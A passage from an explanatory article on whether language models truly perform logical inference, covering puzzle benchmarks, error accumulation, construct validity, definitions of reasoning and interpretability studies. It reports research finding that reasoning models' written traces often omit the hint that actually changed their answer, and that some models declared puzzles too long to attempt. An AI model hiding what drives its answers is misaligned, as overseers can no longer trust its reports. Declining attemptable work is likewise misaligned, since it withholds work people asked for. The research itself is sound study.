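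| Model | Declared the task too long | Tried and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

Two models from the Apple study are at the top of this table, so Lawsen is largely right about them, but the other four models mostly attempted the puzzles and got them wrong. The Apple researchers analyzed only answers in the requested format, which may have excluded many refusals and would explain why they found so many illegal moves. Igbinedion and colleagues also trained a model on successful traces in which it never declared a task too long, and this cut such declarations by more than half. Training can therefore change this behavior, and declaring a task too long is weak evidence of whether the model could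 have solved the puzzle.

Other experiments removed the length problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used puzzles of up to eight discs and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No output was cut off, so the limit was not the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working in dialogue had trouble from four discs onward, usually because they made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

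The same study found the reverse on river crossing. On solvable cases, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The large case is easy because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over a pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. The small cases have few solutions, which the player has to search for. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a problem is to solve, as Lawsen had also argued, though it is a good measure of how many chances there are to make a mistake.

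### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen's other test asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. On this view, the models could find the solution and had failed only at writing out the moves.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the standard program is almost certainly in the training data, so writing it shows little understanding. They compare this to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration. The objection is fair for this test, because the Tower of Hanoi's program is so familiar that the puzzle is a poor choice. It does not apply to programs in general. A correct program solves the puzzle for every number of discs, as a short proof by induction shows, so it is better evidence of a general method than any single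 list of moves.

The Apple study tested this by putting the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. They still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is strong evidence of a problem with execution, because the algorithm determines every move. The evidence from checker jumping is weaker, because the algorithm in that prompt tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to do the whole search.

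Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for such failures. They suggest that at each step the network gives a little weight to irrelevant parts of the text, and that these small errors add up over a long task. A wrong token appears when the total error crosses a threshold. If the error has $q$ independent components, each normally distributed with a spread that grows in proportion to the task's length $c$, the probability of a fully correct answer is

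$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\; \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

Here $r$ measures the noise, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ its incomplete version. With $q = 2$ the formula becomes simple:

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. As in the puzzles, accuracy stays near 100% and then drops quickly, although nothing special happens at any particular length.

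They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using 200,000 prompts. In the Hanoi version, the models had to write the first $c$ moves for ten discs. The discs had shuffled labels, so a memorized solution was useless. The prompt included a rule for choosing each disc, which was to write the move number in binary and count from the right to the first 1. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy fell with length much as the formula predicts.

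The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. It fit again when the prompt prescribed a method. A good fit shows that a sudden collapse is compatible with a model that follows the right method imperfectly, but it does not prove that errors arise as Raju and Netrapalli describe.

They present this as an alternative to the view that reasoning collapses. By the logician's standard, though, accumulating noise is also a failure. Forward chaining is as reliable in its thousandth round as in its first, because it applies the same exact rule each time. A model that knows the right rule and applies it correctly on 99.9% of moves has a 36% chance of listing all 1,023 moves without a mistake. The researchers disagree less about the evidence than about whether "reasoning" includes the reliable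 execution of a known method.

Engineers can add this reliability by building a system around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system called MAKER solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. MAKER splits the task into single moves and has language models vote on each one. Like SIP-BART on SimpleLogic problems, it works by keeping every step small and catching errors before they spread.

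### Tests in 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), the broadest puzzle study of its year, tested older models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, river crossing, Boolean satisfiability and Sudoku, at five or more levels of difficulty. A program checked every solution. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the problems and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%, well ahead of the other models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

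The models' ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth level, while most of the others failed from the third level on. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the fourth level. Nearly every model failed at every level of Sudoku. All the models date from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to the strongest models of December 2026.

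Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a sequence of steps that are consistent and obey the rules, which is close to the logician's definition. They expected genuine step-by-step computation to decline gradually with difficulty and pattern matching to collapse abruptly, so they read the collapse they found as a sign of brittle pattern matching. The inference does not hold, because a model that applied the right rules with only rare slips would also collapse. They themselves point out that if each move is right with probability $p$, a solution of $L$ moves succeeds with probability about $p^L$, and in the Tower of Hanoi $L$ roughly doubles with each disc. With $p = 0.999$, success falls from 97% at five discs to 77% at eight, 36% at ten and 2% at twelve.

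### What a trace is evidence of

The steps a language model writes out could be evidence of inference if they are valid or if the answer depends on them. Either can be true without the other, and experimenters have found both invalid steps and answers that don't depend on the steps.

In the Apple study, researchers extracted every complete solution from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and ran each one in the simulator. On easy puzzles, a correct solution often appeared early in the trace, followed by several wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the wrong solutions came first. On the largest puzzles, no correct solution appeared. In one trace for a river-crossing puzzle with two pairs, both actors cross, which is legal, but the trace then describes a problem that does not exist.

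False steps can even be useful in training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a language model on long traces written by a stronger one. When they used only traces that ended in wrong answers, the model's accuracy was just 3.2% lower than with correct traces. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered accuracy much more. The model therefore seems to have learned mostly the form of a trace, such as trying an approach, checking it and starting again. This skill is useful, but a model can have it and still write steps that do not follow from earlier ones. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, makes a related criticism. It cites work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who found that a trace can look correct and still end in a wrong answer, and who objects to calling traces "thinking".

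A trace can also leave out what determined the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to write long traces, asking each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favors one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

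These models did not need to derive the hinted answer, because the prompt already contained it. On a problem too hard to answer directly, a trace may be much more closely tied to the answer. Written steps let a model reuse an intermediate result without computing it again. Raju and Netrapalli add that writing each result as a definite token removes small errors before the next step, much as the hand-set network for SimpleLogic rounds its truth values to exactly 0 or 1. The advantage of trace-writing models on medium-sized puzzles is consistent with this, but it shows only that the text helps. A reader still has to check the steps to know whether a particular conclusion follows.

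## Does a high score show logical inference?

Papers that credit a network with reasoning usually report its score and leave the rest of the argument unstated. For logical inference, the full argument would be:

1. The answer key lists what each problem's premises entail.
2. The model's answers match the key almost always.
3. Only a system that performs logical inference would match the key so often.
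4. Therefore the model performs logical inference.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if the first premise includes the word "only". Without it, the argument becomes "a system that infers would score well, this model scores well, so it infers". That is invalid in the same way as "if Ann had lunch, Sam made dinner; Sam made dinner; so Ann had lunch".

### The premises and the cases

The claim about the answer key holds for SimpleLogic, where forward chaining produces every answer. It fails for bAbI's induction task, where the story does not determine Greg's color, and for the StepGame items whose answers contradict their stories. It also fails for the databases about countries, whose key includes locations that the rules do not entail.

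Whether a model scores almost perfectly depends on the measure and on the source of the problems. The Recursive Reasoning Network had almost perfect accuracy on second cousins but not almost perfect precision, and the 2019 integration transformer did far better on problems from its own generator than on Rubi's.

The claim that only inference could produce high scores has the most counterexamples. BERT could partly predict SimpleLogic answers from the number of rules, and a network that never saw the stories scored 91% on bAbI's size questions. It is much more plausible that only inference could produce a long proof that Lean has checked.

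A score can also support a hypothesis without proving it, and then the word "only" is unnecessary. Bayes' rule gives the amount of support, here for the hypothesis that a model infers over the hypothesis that it uses a shortcut:

$$\frac{P(\text{inference}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{inference})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{shortcut})}\times\frac{P(\text{inference})}{P(\text{shortcut})}$$

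Suppose a system that infers would pass a test with probability 0.95. A shortcut learned from the same generator would usually pass too, say with probability 0.9, so a pass multiplies the odds that the system infers by only 1.06. If the problems come from another generator, on which the shortcut would pass with probability 0.05, a pass multiplies the odds by 19. Adding more problems from the original generator hardly helps, because both kinds of system would keep passing. BERT did badly on deep problems from the SimpleLogic sampler it was not trained on, which is the more informative kind of test.

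### A system that is always right

A defender of scores can also argue from the case of perfect accuracy. Suppose a network reached the goal that Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz set for theirs and judged entailment correctly on every problem in the problem space. It would be sound and complete on those problems, because both properties depend only on which conclusions a system outputs. Whatever its internal process, it would compute the entailment relation, and anyone who needed only the answers could use it in place of forward chaining.

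This argument is correct, but logical inference also requires valid steps, and perfect performance is very hard to establish. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained small transformers on a deliberately simple task that still allows about 469 billion problems. Testing a million of them per second would take five and a half days. Their other task, finding a path through a tree of 16 points, has about $2\times10^{19}$ possible trees, so testing them all at that speed would take more than 600,000 years. With that many problems, someone has to prove that the system works, as Zhang and colleagues did for the BERT whose parameters they set by hand. The proof requires knowing how the system computes its answers, which the defender had hoped to leave out.

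Another defence is that teachers judge pupils by their answers without observing their thinking. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, hold a related view about language models trained to write long traces. These models learn to imitate people thinking aloud, then use their own text to try approaches, find errors and start again. Kempt and Lavie argue that this imitation is itself a form of reasoning because it solves problems that used to require human reasoning. They would rather ask whether it is human-level than human-like. They accept that it is brittle and attribute this to a lack of common sense and contact with the world.

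They also discuss Felin and Holweg's argument that language models cannot achieve strict deduction because the models lack causal expectations about the world. The Lean proofs of 2026 refute this for mathematics, because language models wrote them and every step is a strict deduction.

The comparison with pupils is weaker than it looks, because teachers know a lot about which abilities go together in people. A student who can integrate $x^3\sin x$ can almost certainly integrate $88x^{42}$, so an examiner doesn't need to test both. The 2019 transformer solved much harder problems than either but got $88x^{42}$ wrong. Teachers also ask pupils to show their working, partly because a right answer alone might be guessed or copied.

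### Construct validity

Psychologists have a similar problem with anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. They call such a property a construct and measure it through something observable, such as a questionnaire score. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it claims to measure. The question for a benchmark labeled "reasoning" is the one Lawrence and Maasch (2026) pose in *What is AI reasoning?*: "are we measuring what we claim we are?"

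Melanie Mitchell recommends the control experiments that psychologists use with animals and infants in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture. Clever Hans, the horse CLEVR is named after, convinced an official commission in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested the horse with questioners who did not know the answer and with questioners whose faces it could not see, and it failed in both conditions. Kaushik and Lipton ran a similar control on memory networks by scrambling the stories.

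Controls can take years to settle a question. In 2007, researchers reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. Five years later, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene, and found that infants preferred whichever puppet appeared in the scene with bouncing. The original team responded with more experiments. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks such exchanges are too rare in AI research, where reviewers often dismiss replications as lacking novelty.

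A control can also examine the reasons behind right answers. Mitchell's group tested three language models from 2025, o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini, on ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked for both the rule and the finished grid. When the grid was right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one case, o3 gave a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid. The stated rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, so they were probably connected to how the models reached their answers.

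A low score also does not always mean that an ability is missing. Psychologists distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (displaying it under test conditions). In CLUTRR, crowd workers often failed on long stories that trained evaluators with unlimited time got right. When given pictures instead of numbers, the models Mitchell tested sometimes gave the right rule but failed to work out the size of the grid.

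Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a similar control on a benchmark of pronoun puzzles. Yanai Elazar and colleagues made the sentences nonsensical, so that people could not be expected to answer correctly. The language model RoBERTa still chose the "right" word at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Elazar concludes that a good score shows only good performance on that dataset. This is a fair reading of a single score, but several tests that differ in wording, length and generator can justify a broader claim, because a shortcut would have to work on all of them.

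### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Nobody can check whether a test measures reasoning without saying what reasoning is. Lawrence and Maasch, who work at Microsoft Research and Cornell Tech, define it as a process of applying rules exactly. They had argued for this at greater length in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (2025). At each step $t$, a system has beliefs $B_t$, evidence $E_t$ received from outside, and a set of rules. It selects a rule $r$ and computes its new beliefs:

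$$B_{t+1}=r(B_t,\,E_{t+1})$$

In the apple example, the stated facts are the evidence, the growing list of facts is the set of beliefs, and the rule about held objects is $r$. The rules may change according to further rules for revising them. A system may learn its rules from data, and the rules may handle uncertainty, as Bayes' rule does. But the system must apply them exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes".

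The definition doesn't cover how a system chooses which rule to apply, and the choice may even be random. In SIP-BART, a network chooses each rule and an ordinary program applies it, so the system fits the definition well up to its final answer.

Lawrence and Maasch call a step valid if it applies one of the system's rules, whether or not the rule preserves truth. The unsound program in the apple example therefore takes valid steps, even though its extra rule led to the conclusion that the pear from the cellar was in the kitchen. They call a step sound if it is valid and its premises, including the rule, are true. Philosophers use "sound" this way for arguments, but the soundness of a procedure such as forward chaining is different.

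They call a system a reasoning zombie if its output resembles reasoning but it lacks the mechanism to apply rules exactly. The name comes from the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. In their view, a perfect reasoning zombie, which would behave like a true reasoner in every circumstance, is only a theoretical possibility. Imperfect ones already exist, and researchers can often expose them. BERT on SimpleLogic would be an example if the rules are those of forward chaining. Clark and colleagues allowed for this possibility when they wrote that their RuleTaker networks could "reason (or emulate reasoning)".

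Lawrence and Maasch answer two objections. The first is that symbolic AI has failed, that hand-written rules lose to general methods with more computing power, and that larger models are enough. They reply that a system can learn its rules, that Lean is a successful symbolic program, and that the claim that scale will be enough is speculation. The proofs of 2026 fit their reply fairly well, since learned models wrote them and Lean's exact rules checked them. The second objection is that good results matter more than guarantees. They agree that a reasoning zombie is good enough for some purposes, but argue that some decisions, in medicine and policing for example, need a valid process.

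The main difficulty with this definition is that almost any program satisfies it for some set of rules. Lawrence and Maasch themselves say that a simple program that predicts each word from how often it followed the previous one satisfies it, because the program applies the rules of probability exactly. A large language model likewise performs its own arithmetic exactly. Whether it reasons therefore depends on which rules a researcher has in mind, so Lawrence and Maasch ask researchers to state a definition before measuring anything.

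Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search that adapts to the problem. A system passes through intermediate states

$$s_1=f_1(x),\quad s_2=f_2(s_1),\quad\dots,\quad s_k=f_k(s_{k-1})$$

where $x$ is the problem. Each state influences which operation $f$ comes next, and the system stops at the first state that meets a stopping condition $H(x,s_k)=1$. Both the route and its length therefore depend on the problem. They trace the idea to John Locke, who described reasoning as a search for intermediate ideas that connect two others.

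They distinguish reasoning from two simpler ways of getting answers right: memorization, which reproduces a text the model has seen, and comprehension, which in their sense relies on learned associations. For example, they cite a question about where Sammy might go to be where the people are, which a model can answer from the association between "people" and "populated areas". Whether a question requires reasoning depends on the model's training as well as on the question. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may answer the next from familiarity.

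Under this definition, a transformer that answers in a single pass has difficulty reasoning because it has a fixed number of layers. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate whether written steps are correct and whether the answer depends on them. The hand-set BERT is hard to classify because it carries out forward chaining but always runs the same number of rounds, so it has no stopping condition of its own.

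Lawrence and Maasch reject equating reasoning with search, because a program can apply a fixed sequence of rules without searching. They quote AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who observed in 1983 that a theorem prover does both at once. It searches for a path to the theorem, and every formula it adds follows from the axioms. Simon associated search with discovery and reasoning with proof. By that distinction, Nwadike and colleagues' definition covers how a system finds an answer but not whether its steps are correct, which has to be measured separately.

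Højer, who would replace "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistical sense, describes a language model as a Markov kernel. This is a function $\kappa$ that takes a text $x$ and returns a probability for every possible next word. Højer argues that training only makes the kernel imitate regularities in its data, so nothing guarantees that its outputs obey logic. To measure how closely they do, Højer proposes two quantities:

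- $\varepsilon_T$ is the most that the probabilities change when someone rewrites the text in a way that preserves its logic, for example by reordering the premises.
- $\delta_r$ measures failure to follow a rule $r$. If $y$ follows from $x$ by the rule, the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1-\delta_r$.

Suppose a model reads that Mary holds the apple and that she is in the kitchen, and it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the apple being in the kitchen. If reversing the order of the two facts lowers that probability to 0.80, then $\varepsilon_T$ is at least 0.15 and $\delta_r$ is at least 0.20. Both would be zero for a perfect reasoner.

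Experiments with older models found large effects of this kind. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (Arakelyan, 2024) includes work in which researchers took sentence pairs that a model had classified correctly and rephrased one sentence without changing its meaning. Ananya reports that the models changed as many as 58% of their decisions on datasets they had not trained on.

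Højer's quantities are useful, but the Markov description is a weak reason to stop using the word "reasoning". Forward chaining is also a Markov process, because the next set of facts depends only on the current one. The hand-set BERT shows that transformers can enforce logical structure, at least up to a fixed depth, although Højer says nobody knows whether language models can do so even in principle.

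### Three hard examples

These definitions, like Bottou's, are easiest to compare on cases where a system gives right answers without valid steps, or takes valid steps without reaching an answer. One is a lookup table that lists the right answer to every problem in a finite problem space. Another is a theorem prover that uses only truth-preserving rules but reaches its time limit before it finds a proof. The last is a right answer after an invalid step, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes.

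| | Lookup table | Prover that runs out of time | 16/64 with the sixes crossed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Full marks | No marks | Full marks |
| Logical inference | No | Yes, but unfinished | No |
| Lawrence and Maasch | Yes, trivially | Yes | No, unless crossing out digits is one of the system's rules |
| Nwadike and colleagues | No, memorization | Yes, if the time limit is not part of the method | Possibly a search, with an invalid step |
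| Højer's quantities | Perfect | Poor | Good for this fraction, poor for most others |

Under Lawrence and Maasch's definition, the lookup table reasons, because looking up an entry is a rule and the table applies it exactly. They discuss a similar case, a program that answers "4" to every question, and acknowledge that fitting their definition is not necessarily meaningful. To exclude the table, a researcher has to name the rules that matter, such as those stated in the problem. Both of Højer's quantities would be zero for the table, which is a perfect result, but Højer says that they measure only the stability of a model's outputs, so the result would not show that the table reasons.

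A lookup table cannot realistically explain most high scores. The tree-path network described below, for example, has 1.2 million parameters, too few to store the answers for $2\times10^{19}$ trees. Shortcuts need far less storage, so even a small network could still use them.

When judging whether a method reasons, it makes more sense to ask whether it would stop by itself once it had an answer than whether its number of steps is fixed. Nwadike and colleagues write that a process with a fixed number of steps cannot implement search. Read literally, this implies that the prover, because of its one-hour limit, is not reasoning even about a theorem that it proves in one second. Accuracy and Højer's $\delta_r$ have a different weakness because they treat a missing answer like a wrong one, as the 2019 integration contest did.

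Benchmarks most easily miss cases like the crossed-out sixes in 16/64, where a bad method gives the right answer. Ananya reports a real example from the time of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Nouha Dziri and colleagues examined language models' multiplications step by step and found that the intermediate results could be completely wrong even when the final product was right. Changing the numbers quickly exposes a bad method. For example, crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A system that always crossed out matching digits would still be reasoning validly in Lawrence and Maasch's sense, but not soundly, because its rule is false.

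### Evidence from inside networks

When two explanations predict the same score, researchers can sometimes decide between them by examining the network's internal values. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) did this for a six-layer transformer that finds paths in trees. Each problem lists, in random order, the 15 links of a tree with 16 numbered points, and names the root and one end point, the goal. The network must output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it was right on 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

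Suppose the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, and point 4 also has a branch to 13. The network must choose between 8 and 13 for its first step, and it can only know which is right by tracing the path back from 9. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it does this inside its layers before it outputs anything:

1. The first layer copies each parent's number to the position of its child, so that every link is stored in one place.
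2. The second layer starts from the goal, 9, finds the link that ends there, and retrieves the parent, 5.
3. Each later layer repeats this with the point just found, retrieving 2, then 8, then 4.

They call this backward chaining, after the symbolic method that works from the question towards the facts. They supported this description with two kinds of experiment. In the first, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict information from the network's internal values. Using the values at the child's position, a probe could identify the whole link with an F1 score of 1.00 after the first layer, compared with 0.11 before it.

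A probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. The second experiment used pairs of different trees that had the same point a given number of levels above the goal. The researchers replaced the output of the layer responsible for finding that point with its output on the other tree. If the layer only finds that point, the exchange should make no difference. For paths of up to five links, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

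Six layers can climb at most five links this way, since the first layer only stores the links. For longer paths, the network also traces pieces of the path in parallel, at positions in the text that it doesn't otherwise need, and then joins them. When Brinkmann and colleagues disturbed those positions, performance fell on long paths but not on short ones. The last two layers add a rule of thumb that favors branches that do not end immediately, a guess that is often right on long paths. The 99.7% score therefore combines something close to logical inference on short paths with a mixture of inference and guessing on long ones, a difference that can't be seen from the score alone.

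Brinkmann and colleagues examined only problems whose links appeared in one particular order, and they say their results do not show that transformers have general reasoning abilities. Maltoni and Ferrara removed a statistical bias from the generated trees, adopted stricter scoring, and repeated the training. Their network reached 99.9%, and they confirmed the mechanism.

Maltoni and Ferrara's own task is closer to SimpleLogic. A problem gives five rules such as A → B and asks whether another, such as A → E, follows from them. They trained a two-layer transformer on 3,072 problems to write out the chain of rules before the answer, and it reached about 100% accuracy on new problems. They found that the network uses forward chaining for rules with one condition. To complete a rule that begins with A, it finds A among the given rules and copies the letter that follows it, say B. It then looks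 for a rule that begins with B. Finally, it checks whether the last letter of the question appears at the end of any rule it has written. In 4,096 new problems, more than 99% of the relevant attention went to the right position in both the completing and chaining steps.

Training did not always produce this procedure. Only about a fifth of runs with the small network succeeded within 250 passes through the data, though 80% of runs with a larger network succeeded.

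They also trained networks to output only yes or no. A larger network with 150,000 examples memorized its training problems and did no better than guessing on new ones. In an earlier version of the experiment, though, a small network had learned to answer correctly without writing any steps. Surprised, Maltoni and Ferrara examined its internals and found no trace of the matching procedure. Further tests showed that it was counting letters. In that version, a "yes" problem was always an unbroken chain of five rules, which uses six different letters, while a "no" problem used seven because it had an extra letter to break the chain.

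On problems from that early generator, a network that chains rules and a network that counts letters could get the same score. They would differ on a problem with a shorter chain and a few unrelated rules, and someone who knew how each network worked could predict this without testing them.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyzes mathematically whether a one-layer transformer can learn the tree task by writing the path from the goal back to the root and then reversing it, so that a longer text makes up for missing layers. Maltoni and Ferrara's experiments also suggest that writing more steps can make up for having few layers. Their two-layer network reached only 54% when it had to output the path from the root, but 99.7% when it could start from the goal and write one step at a time.

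This kind of evidence is strongest for small networks trained on a single task. Maltoni and Ferrara warn that larger language models may use quite different mechanisms. Studies of those models usually cover problems with one or two rule applications, and often cannot rule out that an apparent procedure is a sophisticated shortcut. Outside researchers don't have access to the internal values of many leading models, which is one reason Nwadike and colleagues prefer written steps.

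Researchers with access to a model's internal values can use a probe to test whether the model registers an invalid step. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes experiments in which language models judged worked solutions, some of which reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. The researchers trained a probe to read from these values whether the reasoning was valid, using cases the model had judged correctly. They then tested the probe on held-out solutions with right answers and invalid reasoning. The internal signal of validity was unreliable in these cases, and as the model worked through its evaluation, the signal increasingly reflected whether the final answer was right. A language model that grades another model's steps may therefore miss an invalid one when the answer is correct.
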